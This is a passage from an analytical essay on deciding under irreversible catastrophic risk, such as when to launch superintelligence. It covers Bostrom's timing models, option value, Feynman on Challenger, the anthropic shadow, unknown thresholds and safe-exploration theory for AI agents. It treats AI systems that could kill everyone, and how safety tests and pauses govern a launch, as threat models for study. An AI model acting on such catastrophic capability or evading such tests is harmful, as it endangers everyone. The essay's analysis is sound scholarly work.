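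Bostrom replies that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise and leaves out risk aversion and fairness. He also sees a moral difference between deliberately killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. This reasonably answers the charge that he must approve of the deal, but the later models also involve launching at high risks. The critic notes that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the model that counts only years of life, it is best to launch while there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone. A person could accept every assumption about life expectancy and still think that no one should take such a chance with other people's lives, particularly without their consent.

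### Other treatments

A patient may have alternatives to surgery. Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between superintelligence now and never "a false dichotomy" in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and AI systems built for narrow purposes can speed it up. People who would die too soon to benefit could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

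The simple model can include this objection. Suppose other treatments offer a chance *q* of the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. The break-even risk is then

0.97 × (1 − *q*)

The break-even risk falls only to 87% if *q* is 10%, but to 49% if *q* is 50%. Roughly, people gain from an immediate launch only if it is more likely to work than the alternatives.

Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough could justify much longer delays. If researchers cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose people to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. One commenter objects that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replies that progress against ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation, even though current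 methods may already work. He adds that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could devastate the world in the meantime. These are reasons to think *q* is low, but he does not estimate it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to refuse forever either, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about the odds. His first timing model still applies to someone who puts the launch risk at 99%. That person should wait about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and should never launch if it doesn't fall.

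## When is it better to wait for information?

In Bostrom's timing models, waiting helps because safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Waiting can also help when the danger stays the same, because people may learn before the launch whether it is real.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a project gains 100 with a probability of 0.85 and otherwise causes an irreversible loss of 400. Refusing it is worth zero. Going ahead now is worth

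0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25

Now suppose a reliable test will be ready in a year, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 times the same gain today. Someone who waits will go ahead only if the test shows that the project is sound, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.85 × 100 = 76.5

If no test arrives, the person who waited faces the same gamble a year later, worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Going ahead at once is worth 25, so waiting is better only if the person learns something by it. The test adds 54 to the value of waiting. This extra amount is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

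Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner who can develop a wilderness now or later but can never restore it. If the planner expects to learn how much people will value the wilderness, preserving it for now has extra value, even if the planner is neutral about risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD lists three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Without irreversibility, waiting may no longer be the better choice. If the owner could undo a failed project for 40, going ahead at once would be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 40 = 79, slightly more than waiting.

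Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book applied similar reasoning to business investment. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset. Building uses up the option, so the factory has to be worth enough to cover both what it costs and the lost chance to wait. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how this relates to the earlier idea. In the example, the option value of 54 is the difference in value between waiting with a test and waiting without one. An investor would compare waiting with a test to going ahead now and get 51.5. The difference of 2.5 is the loss from the delay itself.

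The test doesn't have to be very good. If it passes every sound project and catches only one faulty project in twenty, waiting is still worth 25.2. A fully reliable test is worth waiting for even if it takes eleven years. The earlier example of a free test showed that testing can also make an otherwise bad project worth pursuing, unless failure would be so harmful that even rarely missing a fault is too dangerous.

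All of this assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people can learn only by going ahead, waiting loses its advantage.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power stations that must install equipment to clean their smoke. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the owners can't get their money back. These sunk costs are a reason to delay the policy. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and the damage to ecosystems may be permanent. Pindyck calls avoiding this damage a "sunk benefit" of acting early, which is a reason not to wait.

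Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension. People who expect to learn more about climate change may want to emit less today in case the damage is irreversible, or invest less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted. In an earlier Kolstad model, which Pindyck summarises, faster learning lowers today's emissions when precautions have no sunk cost. When part of their cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower today's emissions.

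Pindyck works out how much sunk costs matter when the harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends stopping emissions once the expected harm avoided equals the cost. In Pindyck's model, the government should wait until the harm is higher than that by a factor of *b*/(*b* − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

*b* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²)

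where *r* is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm typically changes in a year. At a discount rate of 4%, the factor is 1.4 if σ is 10%, 2 if it is 20%, and 3.7 if it is 40%. The greater the uncertainty, the longer the government should hold off.

This version of the model tends to favour delay because total damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, so emitting today never makes tomorrow's emissions more harmful. Only the sunk cost of the policy creates an option value. Saphores and Carr instead study uncertainty about the environment and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. When that uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects and there is no simple result, but when it is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. Great uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify either waiting or acting now.

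In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a precautionary principle based on option value: regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He adds that sometimes every available choice risks irreversible harm. In *Irreversibility* (2010), he also points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Some people who call a loss irreversible mean that it removes later choices, while others mean that nothing could replace what is lost. Only the removal of later choices gives a reason to wait for information. If what is lost is irreplaceable, the loss is larger, which may be a reason to refuse the gamble altogether.

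Lost benefits can also be hard to recover. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the missing inventions may only have been delayed, but patients who died in the meantime did not benefit from them.

In the worked example, the year's delay could carry its own chance of an irreversible loss of 400, as it might for someone with a serious illness. Waiting for the reliable test would then be better than going ahead only if that chance were below about 11%. Both options risk an irreversible loss, so treating only one of the losses as irreversible would bias the comparison.

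### When learning makes caution less urgent

Even when only one option risks harm, the prospect of learning may be a reason to take fewer precautions today. Suppose there is an even chance that a product will cause damage of 200 unless the government takes precautions, which cost 30 this year or 50 next year. If nobody expects to learn anything, the government should spend the 30 now. If a study will show by next year whether the product is dangerous, waiting has an expected cost of only 0.5 × 50 = 25 (ignoring discounting), so the government should wait. The study weakens the case for early precautions because precautions taken next year would still work. If next year were too late, the government should spend the 30 now, with or without the study.

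In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for telling the two kinds of case apart. Let *c* be today's exposure to a possible danger, such as the amount of a pollutant people release, and let *p* stand for the probabilities they will assign to the possible levels of harm once they have learned more. Let *j*(*c*, *p*) be the highest value they can then expect from the future. Any improvement in information lowers the best level of exposure today if and only if

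∂*j*/∂*c* is concave in *p*

and raises it if the expression is convex. Better information spreads beliefs out, because people become more confident that the harm is high or that it is low. When a function is concave, spreading out its inputs lowers its average. Under Epstein's condition, better information therefore lowers the expected future payoff from extra exposure today.

The condition is hard to check directly. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, turn it into a condition on people's attitudes to risk. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic good in two periods, *c*₁ now and *c*₂ later. A fraction *d* of the first amount remains toxic in the second period, and each unit then present causes an unknown damage *x*. The later payoff is

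*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*dc*₁ + *c*₂))

where *v* is a utility function. Before choosing *c*₂, people receive some information about *x*. They can use it to avoid wasteful precautions and expect to be better off, which makes them more relaxed about consuming today. But their later consumption also becomes harder to predict, because it depends on what they learn, and this uncertainty is a reason to hold back now.

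The balance depends on two measures:

*A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″

*A* is risk aversion. *P* is "prudence", which measures how strongly a person saves when the future becomes riskier. If the risk is small, or the damage can take only two values, better information reduces consumption today if and only if

*P* ≥ 2*A*

The condition therefore requires a person to be at least twice as prudent as they are risk-averse, so being cautious about risk is not enough. For the utility functions in Jones's calculations, where γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses value, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is at most 1. At exactly 1, better information makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle which way the effect goes. For utility functions outside a standard family, the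 answer can also change with the details of the risk.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. In a second version of the model, Gollier and colleagues assume that nobody can remove the toxic good faster than it decays. They compare having no information with having a signal that moves an even chance to 70% or 30%. When γ is 0.5, the signal cuts the best consumption today from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. When γ is 2, better information raises consumption today if there is no irreversibility. With irreversibility, the two effects oppose each other, and consumption falls at some levels of information and rises at others.

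These mixed results arise where people choose how much risk to take and can adjust later, whereas the owner of the single project had an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about option value need changing when the amount of development can vary. A comparison with one pull of a trigger hides this difference, because pulling a trigger is all-or-nothing.

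### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up growth but may prove very harmful. Each industry chooses between an old technology and the new one. If a disaster occurs, the new technology causes damage in every industry using it, and some industries can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

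Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that it is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. As long as nothing happens, Bayes' rule makes μ fall at the rate

λμ(1 − μ)

As society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, it should use it in more industries, starting with those where the possible damage is smallest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology cannot go back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table, calculated from their formula, shows what share of industries should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has happened.

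| Years | Chance that a disaster is coming | Share adopting, 2.6% growth | Share adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption begins slowly and then speeds up. The faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner but take longer to reach every industry. One reason is that its potential damage also grows faster. The other is that when growth is close to the discount rate (4% here), most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it. This result depends on the damage being large. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more widely.

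Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm's own loss is the square root of the loss to society. At 2.6% growth, all industries adopt within about 31 years, compared with about 43 years under the best plan. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring the most dangerous industries from using it until society knows more.

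The model's weakest assumption is about how society learns. μ, the chance that a disaster is coming, falls as time passes without one, no matter how many industries use the technology. With 2.6% growth, no industry should use it for about the first 18 years, yet μ still falls from 20% to about 9% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for a technology in limited use, but much less so for one that nobody uses. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk.

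The disaster they describe also leaves the economy running. It makes some industries permanently worse, but society can still choose what to do in the others. The case for gradual adoption is weaker if a failure in the first industry could ruin everything, because starting small would not limit the loss.

### Letting test results decide

Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a model in which developers learn from safety tests. A newly finished system has a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of killing everyone, and the developers consider all seven values equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time this work cuts the remaining risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

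By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. But a pass is weak evidence of real safety, because a system with a 64% chance of killing everyone still passes more than a third of the time. A pass also barely helps to tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom says the tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible".

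The developers therefore need a policy instead of a fixed launch date. At each moment, they use all the test results so far to decide whether to launch or wait for more safety work and perhaps another test. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the end, with the same discounting, improvement in the quality of life and mild risk aversion as before. The table compares this policy with the best fixed delay in four of his eight scenarios. Waits start on the day the system is finished, and "later progress" is the yearly fall in risk after the first 16 months.

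| Scenario | Wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, later progress 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| System exists now, later progress 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| System exists in 5 years, later progress 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| System exists in 20 years, later progress 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

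In the second scenario, tests bring the launch forward by two years on average and slightly raise the average risk. The developers still do better by the model's standard, because tests let them launch a probably safe system sooner than a probably dangerous one. In the first scenario, a system that started at 1% waits 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99% waits 8.9 years.

Bostrom reports that tests raise expected utility by between 0.06% and 3.6%. He attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. In the first scenario, the developers run three tests in the first 20 months, but the fourth comes more than four years later. After nearly nine years of safety work, a system that started with a 99% risk still has a risk of roughly 40%, and the best policy is to launch many such systems around then.

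Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results affect what they do. (Whether any one developer is able to stop while others continue is a separate problem.) In the worked example, a reliable test is no better than one that misses half the faulty projects if the owner acts on its results only half the time. Waiting for the results is then worth 49.5, instead of 76.5 if the owner always acted on them.

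Decision-makers also have to go ahead when the results are good enough. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He compares this to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water, and imagines people saying "not today" each time the launch date arrives. An owner who waits and then launches regardless of the test result gets 22.5, and one who never launches gets nothing.

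## Can we learn by trial and error if one error is fatal?

Waiting for a test helps only if somebody can run the test without causing the disaster. For some dangers, the only way to find out is to go ahead. People who do so can use what they learn only if they survive, and even then they have usually learned less than they think.

### What survival proves

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Managers had often accepted a known fault because earlier shuttles had flown with it and come back. Feynman objected that in Russian roulette a safe first shot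 is "little comfort for the next".

One such fault was in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal a third of its radius deep. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor. The designers had not meant the seals to erode, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

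Past flights provide some evidence when the odds are unknown. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. Suppose someone initially thought the managers and the engineers were equally likely to be right. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers', so those flights would have lowered the probability that the engineers were right only from 50% to 44%. Lowering it to 1% would have taken 458 safe flights. A single loss is a thousand times more likely on the engineers' estimate, so as evidence it outweighs 688 safe flights.

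Someone who started with no idea at all, and thought every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely, would put the risk of the next flight after *n* safe ones at

1/(*n* + 2)

That is one in 26 after 24 flights. To reach the managers' figure in this way, NASA would have needed 99,998 safe flights.

Surviving is strong evidence against a danger only if the danger would probably have killed you had it been real. A person who relies on survival alone to cut the odds that a danger is real to a tenth of what they were has to take risks that would kill them nine times out of ten if it were real. So nobody can plan to learn much this way safely.

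Smaller failures provide information with much less harm. By Feynman's count, the shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, because engineers studied each one and fixed many of the causes. Of nearly 2,900 flights of rockets in general, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Many of those failures exposed design errors in new rockets, so Feynman thought one in 50 was a more reasonable rate for mature ones.

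Learning from small failures requires people to count them as failures. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA moved towards counting only a blade that broke completely, and no shuttle engine had ever failed by that definition.

### Records that only survivors can read

We can learn from risks that people have already taken without taking new ones. Suppose someone in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon, thought a yearly risk of nuclear war of a third of a percent, 1% or 3% equally likely. After 77 years without a nuclear war, the probabilities of those three rates would be 58%, 35% and 7%, and the average estimate of the yearly risk would have fallen from 1.44% to about 0.76%. Averaged over the three rates, the risk of a nuclear war in the next century would still be about 45%.

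Some people object that looking back on peace proves nothing, because nobody could look back on a war that had killed everyone. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, which rejects this argument, summarizes it as the claim that even if humanity had destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, we would still have been born in one of the others.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made the idea precise in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption that people survive only one time in ten, eruptions will strike about 500 planets and leave survivors on about 50. Together with the 500 planets that escaped, that makes 550 inhabited planets, of which only one in eleven has an eruption in its past. The true risk, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows with the deadliness of the eruption, and an eruption that nobody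 can survive never appears in anyone's history. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history when the event is certain to cause extinction.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence that anyone is still alive. Suppose people look back over eleven periods, find one eruption, and ask whether the risk per period is one in eleven or one in two. Surviving all eleven periods is 281 times more likely at the lower risk. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times more likely at the higher risk, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by 72 to one, the same ratio as for a coin that has landed heads once in eleven tosses.

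To test whether the observer's own survival matters, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She would have seen a fatal eruption if there had been one, while an Earthling could not have. But both know the same facts about the Earth's history, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate.

Selection can still mislead people who pick survivors to study. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He would learn a great deal if he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100. The dispute about the anthropic shadow is largely about which of these cases our own survival resembles. Thomas has the better argument, since the alternative makes ordinary reasoning about chances depend on how many people an outcome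 would leave alive.

Even so, a short history cannot rule out a small risk. The chance of getting through 77 years is 93% at a yearly risk of one in 1,000 and 99% at one in 10,000, so 77 years of peace barely help us tell the two risks apart.

### Thresholds nobody can see

In these examples the danger returns in every period, however often people have survived it. When disaster instead comes from crossing a threshold whose position is uncertain, the cumulative risk depends on how far people go, not on how much time passes. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and people have already reached 40 without harm. It must then lie in the remaining 60 units, so moving to 50 carries a risk of 10/60, the same one in six as Russian roulette. Staying at 40 adds no risk, no matter how long people stay there.

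Nor do small steps help by themselves. Going from 40 to 50 one unit at a time gives a chance of survival of

59/60 × 58/59 × … × 50/51 = 50/60

which is the same as for a single jump. Slow progress is safer only if it leaves time to find the threshold in some other way, or if there is a warning before the edge. As with a revolver whose cylinder is spun only once, each safe step also makes the next one more dangerous. Going on from 50 to 60 carries a risk of one in five.

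How far to go depends on what is at stake. Suppose each further unit is worth 1 and crossing the threshold costs *D*. With *x* units already safe, the next unit carries a risk of 1/(100 − *x*), so it is worth taking as long as

*D*/(100 − *x*) < 1

If *D* is 50, people at 40 should go on to 50 and then stop for good. If *D* is more than 60, they should stay where they are.

People who have inherited a position of 60 should stay there too, even if *D* is 50 and they would never have chosen to go that far. They have nothing to gain by going back, since 60 has turned out to be safe. Tsur and Zemel found this pattern in 1994 in their work on natural catastrophes. The best policy is to stay put anywhere within a certain range of positions. Below the range, people should advance to its lower end, and above it they should retreat for ordinary reasons, such as the steady damage from pollution. Refusal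 here means going no further, which demands much less than giving up everything gained so far.

Lemoine and Traeger applied similar reasoning to climate change in their 2014 article *Watch Your Step*. The policymaker in their model learns in each period whether the latest warming has set off an abrupt and irreversible change in the climate. In their simulations, the possibility of such a change lowers the best peak temperature by up to half a degree Celsius.

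In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, people become more confident just because time passes. But if disaster strikes only above some unknown threshold, people who spend a century at level 40 learn nothing about whether level 41 is safe.

### When harm comes late

The claim that staying put is safe assumes that disaster strikes as soon as anyone crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, drop that assumption. They open with the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point where rapid melting becomes unavoidable, although nobody can see yet whether it has. They also describe a skater on thin ice. The first crack triggers the disaster, but the ice holds for a while, and the damage depends on how far the skater is from shore when it breaks.

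They call the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a disaster that has not yet arrived the "legacy of the past". In the earlier example of a threshold between 0 and 100, suppose that people jump from 40 to 50 and that a disaster, once triggered, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The table shows how the legacy shrinks as people stay at 50 without a disaster.

| Years since the jump | Chance that disaster is on its way |
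|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 10.8% |
| 20 | 6.9% |
| 50 | 1.6% |

Staying at 50 is therefore dangerous for decades. The hazard rate is about 0.8% in the first year and then declines, so the risk seems to people to come from staying at 50, although they incurred it all in the step that took them there. The pace of the advance also matters. If they had moved steadily from 40 to 50 over ten years without incident, the legacy on arrival would be 13.6%, though someone who took the ten quiet years as proof of safety would estimate it at zero.

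What people should do about a large legacy depends on whether they can still limit the damage. Liski and Salanié first consider cases in which turning back achieves little. The point at which to stop advancing is then where the gain from one more small step equals

λ/(λ + ρ) × [(1 − *s*)*hD* + *sD*′]

In this formula, *s* is the legacy, λ is the yearly rate at which a triggered disaster arrives, and ρ is the discount rate. *D* is the damage, *h* is the chance per unit that the next step crosses the threshold, and *D*′ is the extra damage from being one unit further along when disaster strikes. Only the risk of triggering a disaster matters if none is on its way, and only the extra damage matters if one certainly is. When that extra damage is small, a larger legacy is a reason to go further, because people may as well enjoy the benefits before disaster strikes.

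The advice reverses when turning back prevents much of the damage. In a pandemic, for example, the threshold might be the number of infections at which hospitals collapse. If infections have just risen fast, a government that puts a high value on life should impose a strict lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the government becomes more confident that the earlier rise did no lasting harm, and it should let infections return to their former level or above. A government in the same position after a slow rise may not need a lockdown.

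People therefore need to know both their present position and how they reached it. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) study a similar problem, in which passing an unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely. They relate the precautionary principle to cases where decision-makers cannot observe what their predecessors did.

### Learning in a world with traps

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually improves. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove that if an agent is guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to end up behaving as well as possible from the situation it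 has reached, then it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1.

The reason is that an agent with this guarantee has to keep trying everything, since an action that has always turned out badly might do better next time. If the agent can still destroy itself, it eventually will. It can avoid this only by losing every opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation because an agent acting in the real world would have to lose most of its powers first. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad counts as behaving perfectly.

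The theorem assumes "No Heaven", a condition under which no course of action brings almost the highest possible reward forever. An agent that found such a course could stop exploring. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any environment in advance. People can usually rule some out, and they rarely insist on finding the best way to live. The theorem shows that no agent can search completely for the best option and also stay safe forever, but an agent that settles for a good option may survive.

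Engineers often avoid this problem by returning an agent to the start after each failure. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is about agents that must work without such resets. If their risk of making an irreversible mistake never falls below some fixed level above zero, they are certain to make one eventually, as with any constant hazard rate. Irreversible mistakes can also be hard to recognise. Some detectors look for them by checking whether events could have happened in reverse order, but they can miss an object that has rolled out of a robot's reach, because once the object lies still, the scene looks the same forwards and backwards.

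### Surviving long enough to explore

A series of small losses can also cause ruin. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown odds and must stop when the money runs out. In the usual version of the problem, the gambler can't go broke, so it makes sense to try every machine early and then play the best one. When the gambler can go broke, losses from those early trials may end the game. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy is best for every set of machines.

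The safest machine may also not be the one that pays most on average. Suppose the first machine wins a dollar 10% of the time, loses one 1% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, for an average gain of 9 cents a round. The second wins a dollar 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time, for an average gain of 20 cents. Someone who starts with $3 and always plays the first machine has a 0.1% chance of ever going broke. On the second machine, the chance is 30% starting with $3, but only 0.03% starting with $20. A gambler who knew these odds should start on the first machine and move to the second after building up some savings.

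Since the gambler does not know the odds, Riou and colleagues recommend sticking at first with whatever machine seems to work, trying others only once there is enough money to absorb the losses, and then settling on the best one. Their results assume that the gambler can lose no more than a fixed amount in any round and that at least one machine offers a chance of lasting survival. These assumptions fit an investor, or a medical trial that an ethics committee will stop if too many patients do badly, but not a danger that can destroy everything in the first round.

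### Asking someone who knows

The simplest such danger is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has to choose between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. However cautious or clever the agent is, it can't tell which to choose without outside information.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Stuart Russell, who compares AI development to roulette, let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances in each round. This is much stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per round shrink towards zero. An agent that makes a mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets the usual standard, even though it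 would die in the first round if mistakes were fatal. After a million rounds it has made 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of 0.1% that is still falling.

Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor. Their second result is that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes are fatal. Over a long enough time, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask for help.

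This requires that what the mentor does in one situation be nearly as safe in similar situations. A hidden threshold breaks that assumption, since a value of 49 may be safe and 50 fatal. The mentor must also know how to avoid catastrophe, because the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. A surgical robot can ask a surgeon, but humanity has no such mentor for the arrival of superintelligence or a full nuclear war, because nobody has yet been through either.

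Two later papers change the assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent with a mentor can earn high rewards as well as stay safe, without resets and with no limit on the number of situations it may meet. But the guarantee becomes much weaker as situations become more complicated. If an agent needs *n* numbers to describe a situation, the limit on its total loss after *T* steps grows roughly in proportion to

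*T* to the power of (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)

Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 after a million steps when *n* is 1, and more than 500,000 when *n* is 10.

Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to start learning and can only keep abstaining. If some situations are familiar enough, it can succeed by acting only in those, and abstaining even there when the evidence already shows that acting does harm.

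Abstaining in this model is a formal version of refusal, and an agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened otherwise. The model also assumes that abstaining is perfectly safe, which is not true for a patient with heart disease.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary agents with one that assigns no probability to whether its world contains traps and plans for the worst case. When the chance of a risky world was only 1%, the cautious agent did substantially worse than the others.

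### The case for making mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument for learning from mistakes in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He objected to a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids people to try anything until they can show that it will do no harm. People often can't show this without trying, so the rule would stop many harmless things, including some that would have made life safer. Wildavsky preferred that a society run many small trials and be able to recover from the ones that fail, rather than try to foresee every danger.

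Engineers found most of the faults in the shuttle's engines by running them, which supports Wildavsky's view. But Wildavsky also discussed an objection from Robert Goodin, a philosopher who opposed nuclear power. Goodin held that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them immediately. The ice sheet fails the second condition, because people may not recognise the error for decades.

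The economist Joshua Gans reaches a conclusion about AI that is close to Wildavsky's. In a 2024 paper, he notes that proposals to delay AI until we understand its harms assume that we can learn about them while we wait. If some harms appear only when people use AI in the real world, delay postpones the learning, and faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. His case is stronger when people can reverse the adoption.

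The kind of trial matters a great deal, as the project that gains 100 with a probability of 0.85 and otherwise loses 400 shows. Suppose the owner can't test the project separately, but can try it at a tenth of its full size this year and complete it next year if no harm appears. As before, a gain or loss next year counts for 0.9 times as much as one today.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead in full now | 25 |
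| Wait a year and learn nothing | 22.5 |
| Small trial, loss also a tenth, any harm appears within the year | 71 |
| Small trial, loss also a tenth, half of faulty projects show no harm in time | 47 |
| Small trial that can cause the full loss | 17 |

A small trial is by far the best choice if it puts only a little at risk and any harm appears quickly. If the harm is delayed, the trial loses about a third of its value, because the owner will sometimes complete a faulty project that seemed to work. If the trial can cause the full loss, it is worse than going ahead in full, because the owner takes the whole risk immediately but has to wait for most of the benefit.

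Wildavsky and Gans are therefore right about many technologies, including many uses of AI that can do only local and visible harm. Their argument does not cover a trial, however small, that could itself cause ruin. A small trial also teaches us about the full project only if both would fail for the same reasons, which is uncertain when the trial uses a weaker AI system than the one people are worried about.

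## Can a gradual process still contain one decisive attempt?

Developers can experiment safely only on AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. They build AI through a long series of such systems, and most of their mistakes do little lasting harm. Yudkowsky argues that humanity will still get only one chance at superintelligence. If he is right, the series contains a critical try, an attempt whose failure would rule out any further attempt. (Bostrom's models, with their single launch date, assume one for simplicity.)

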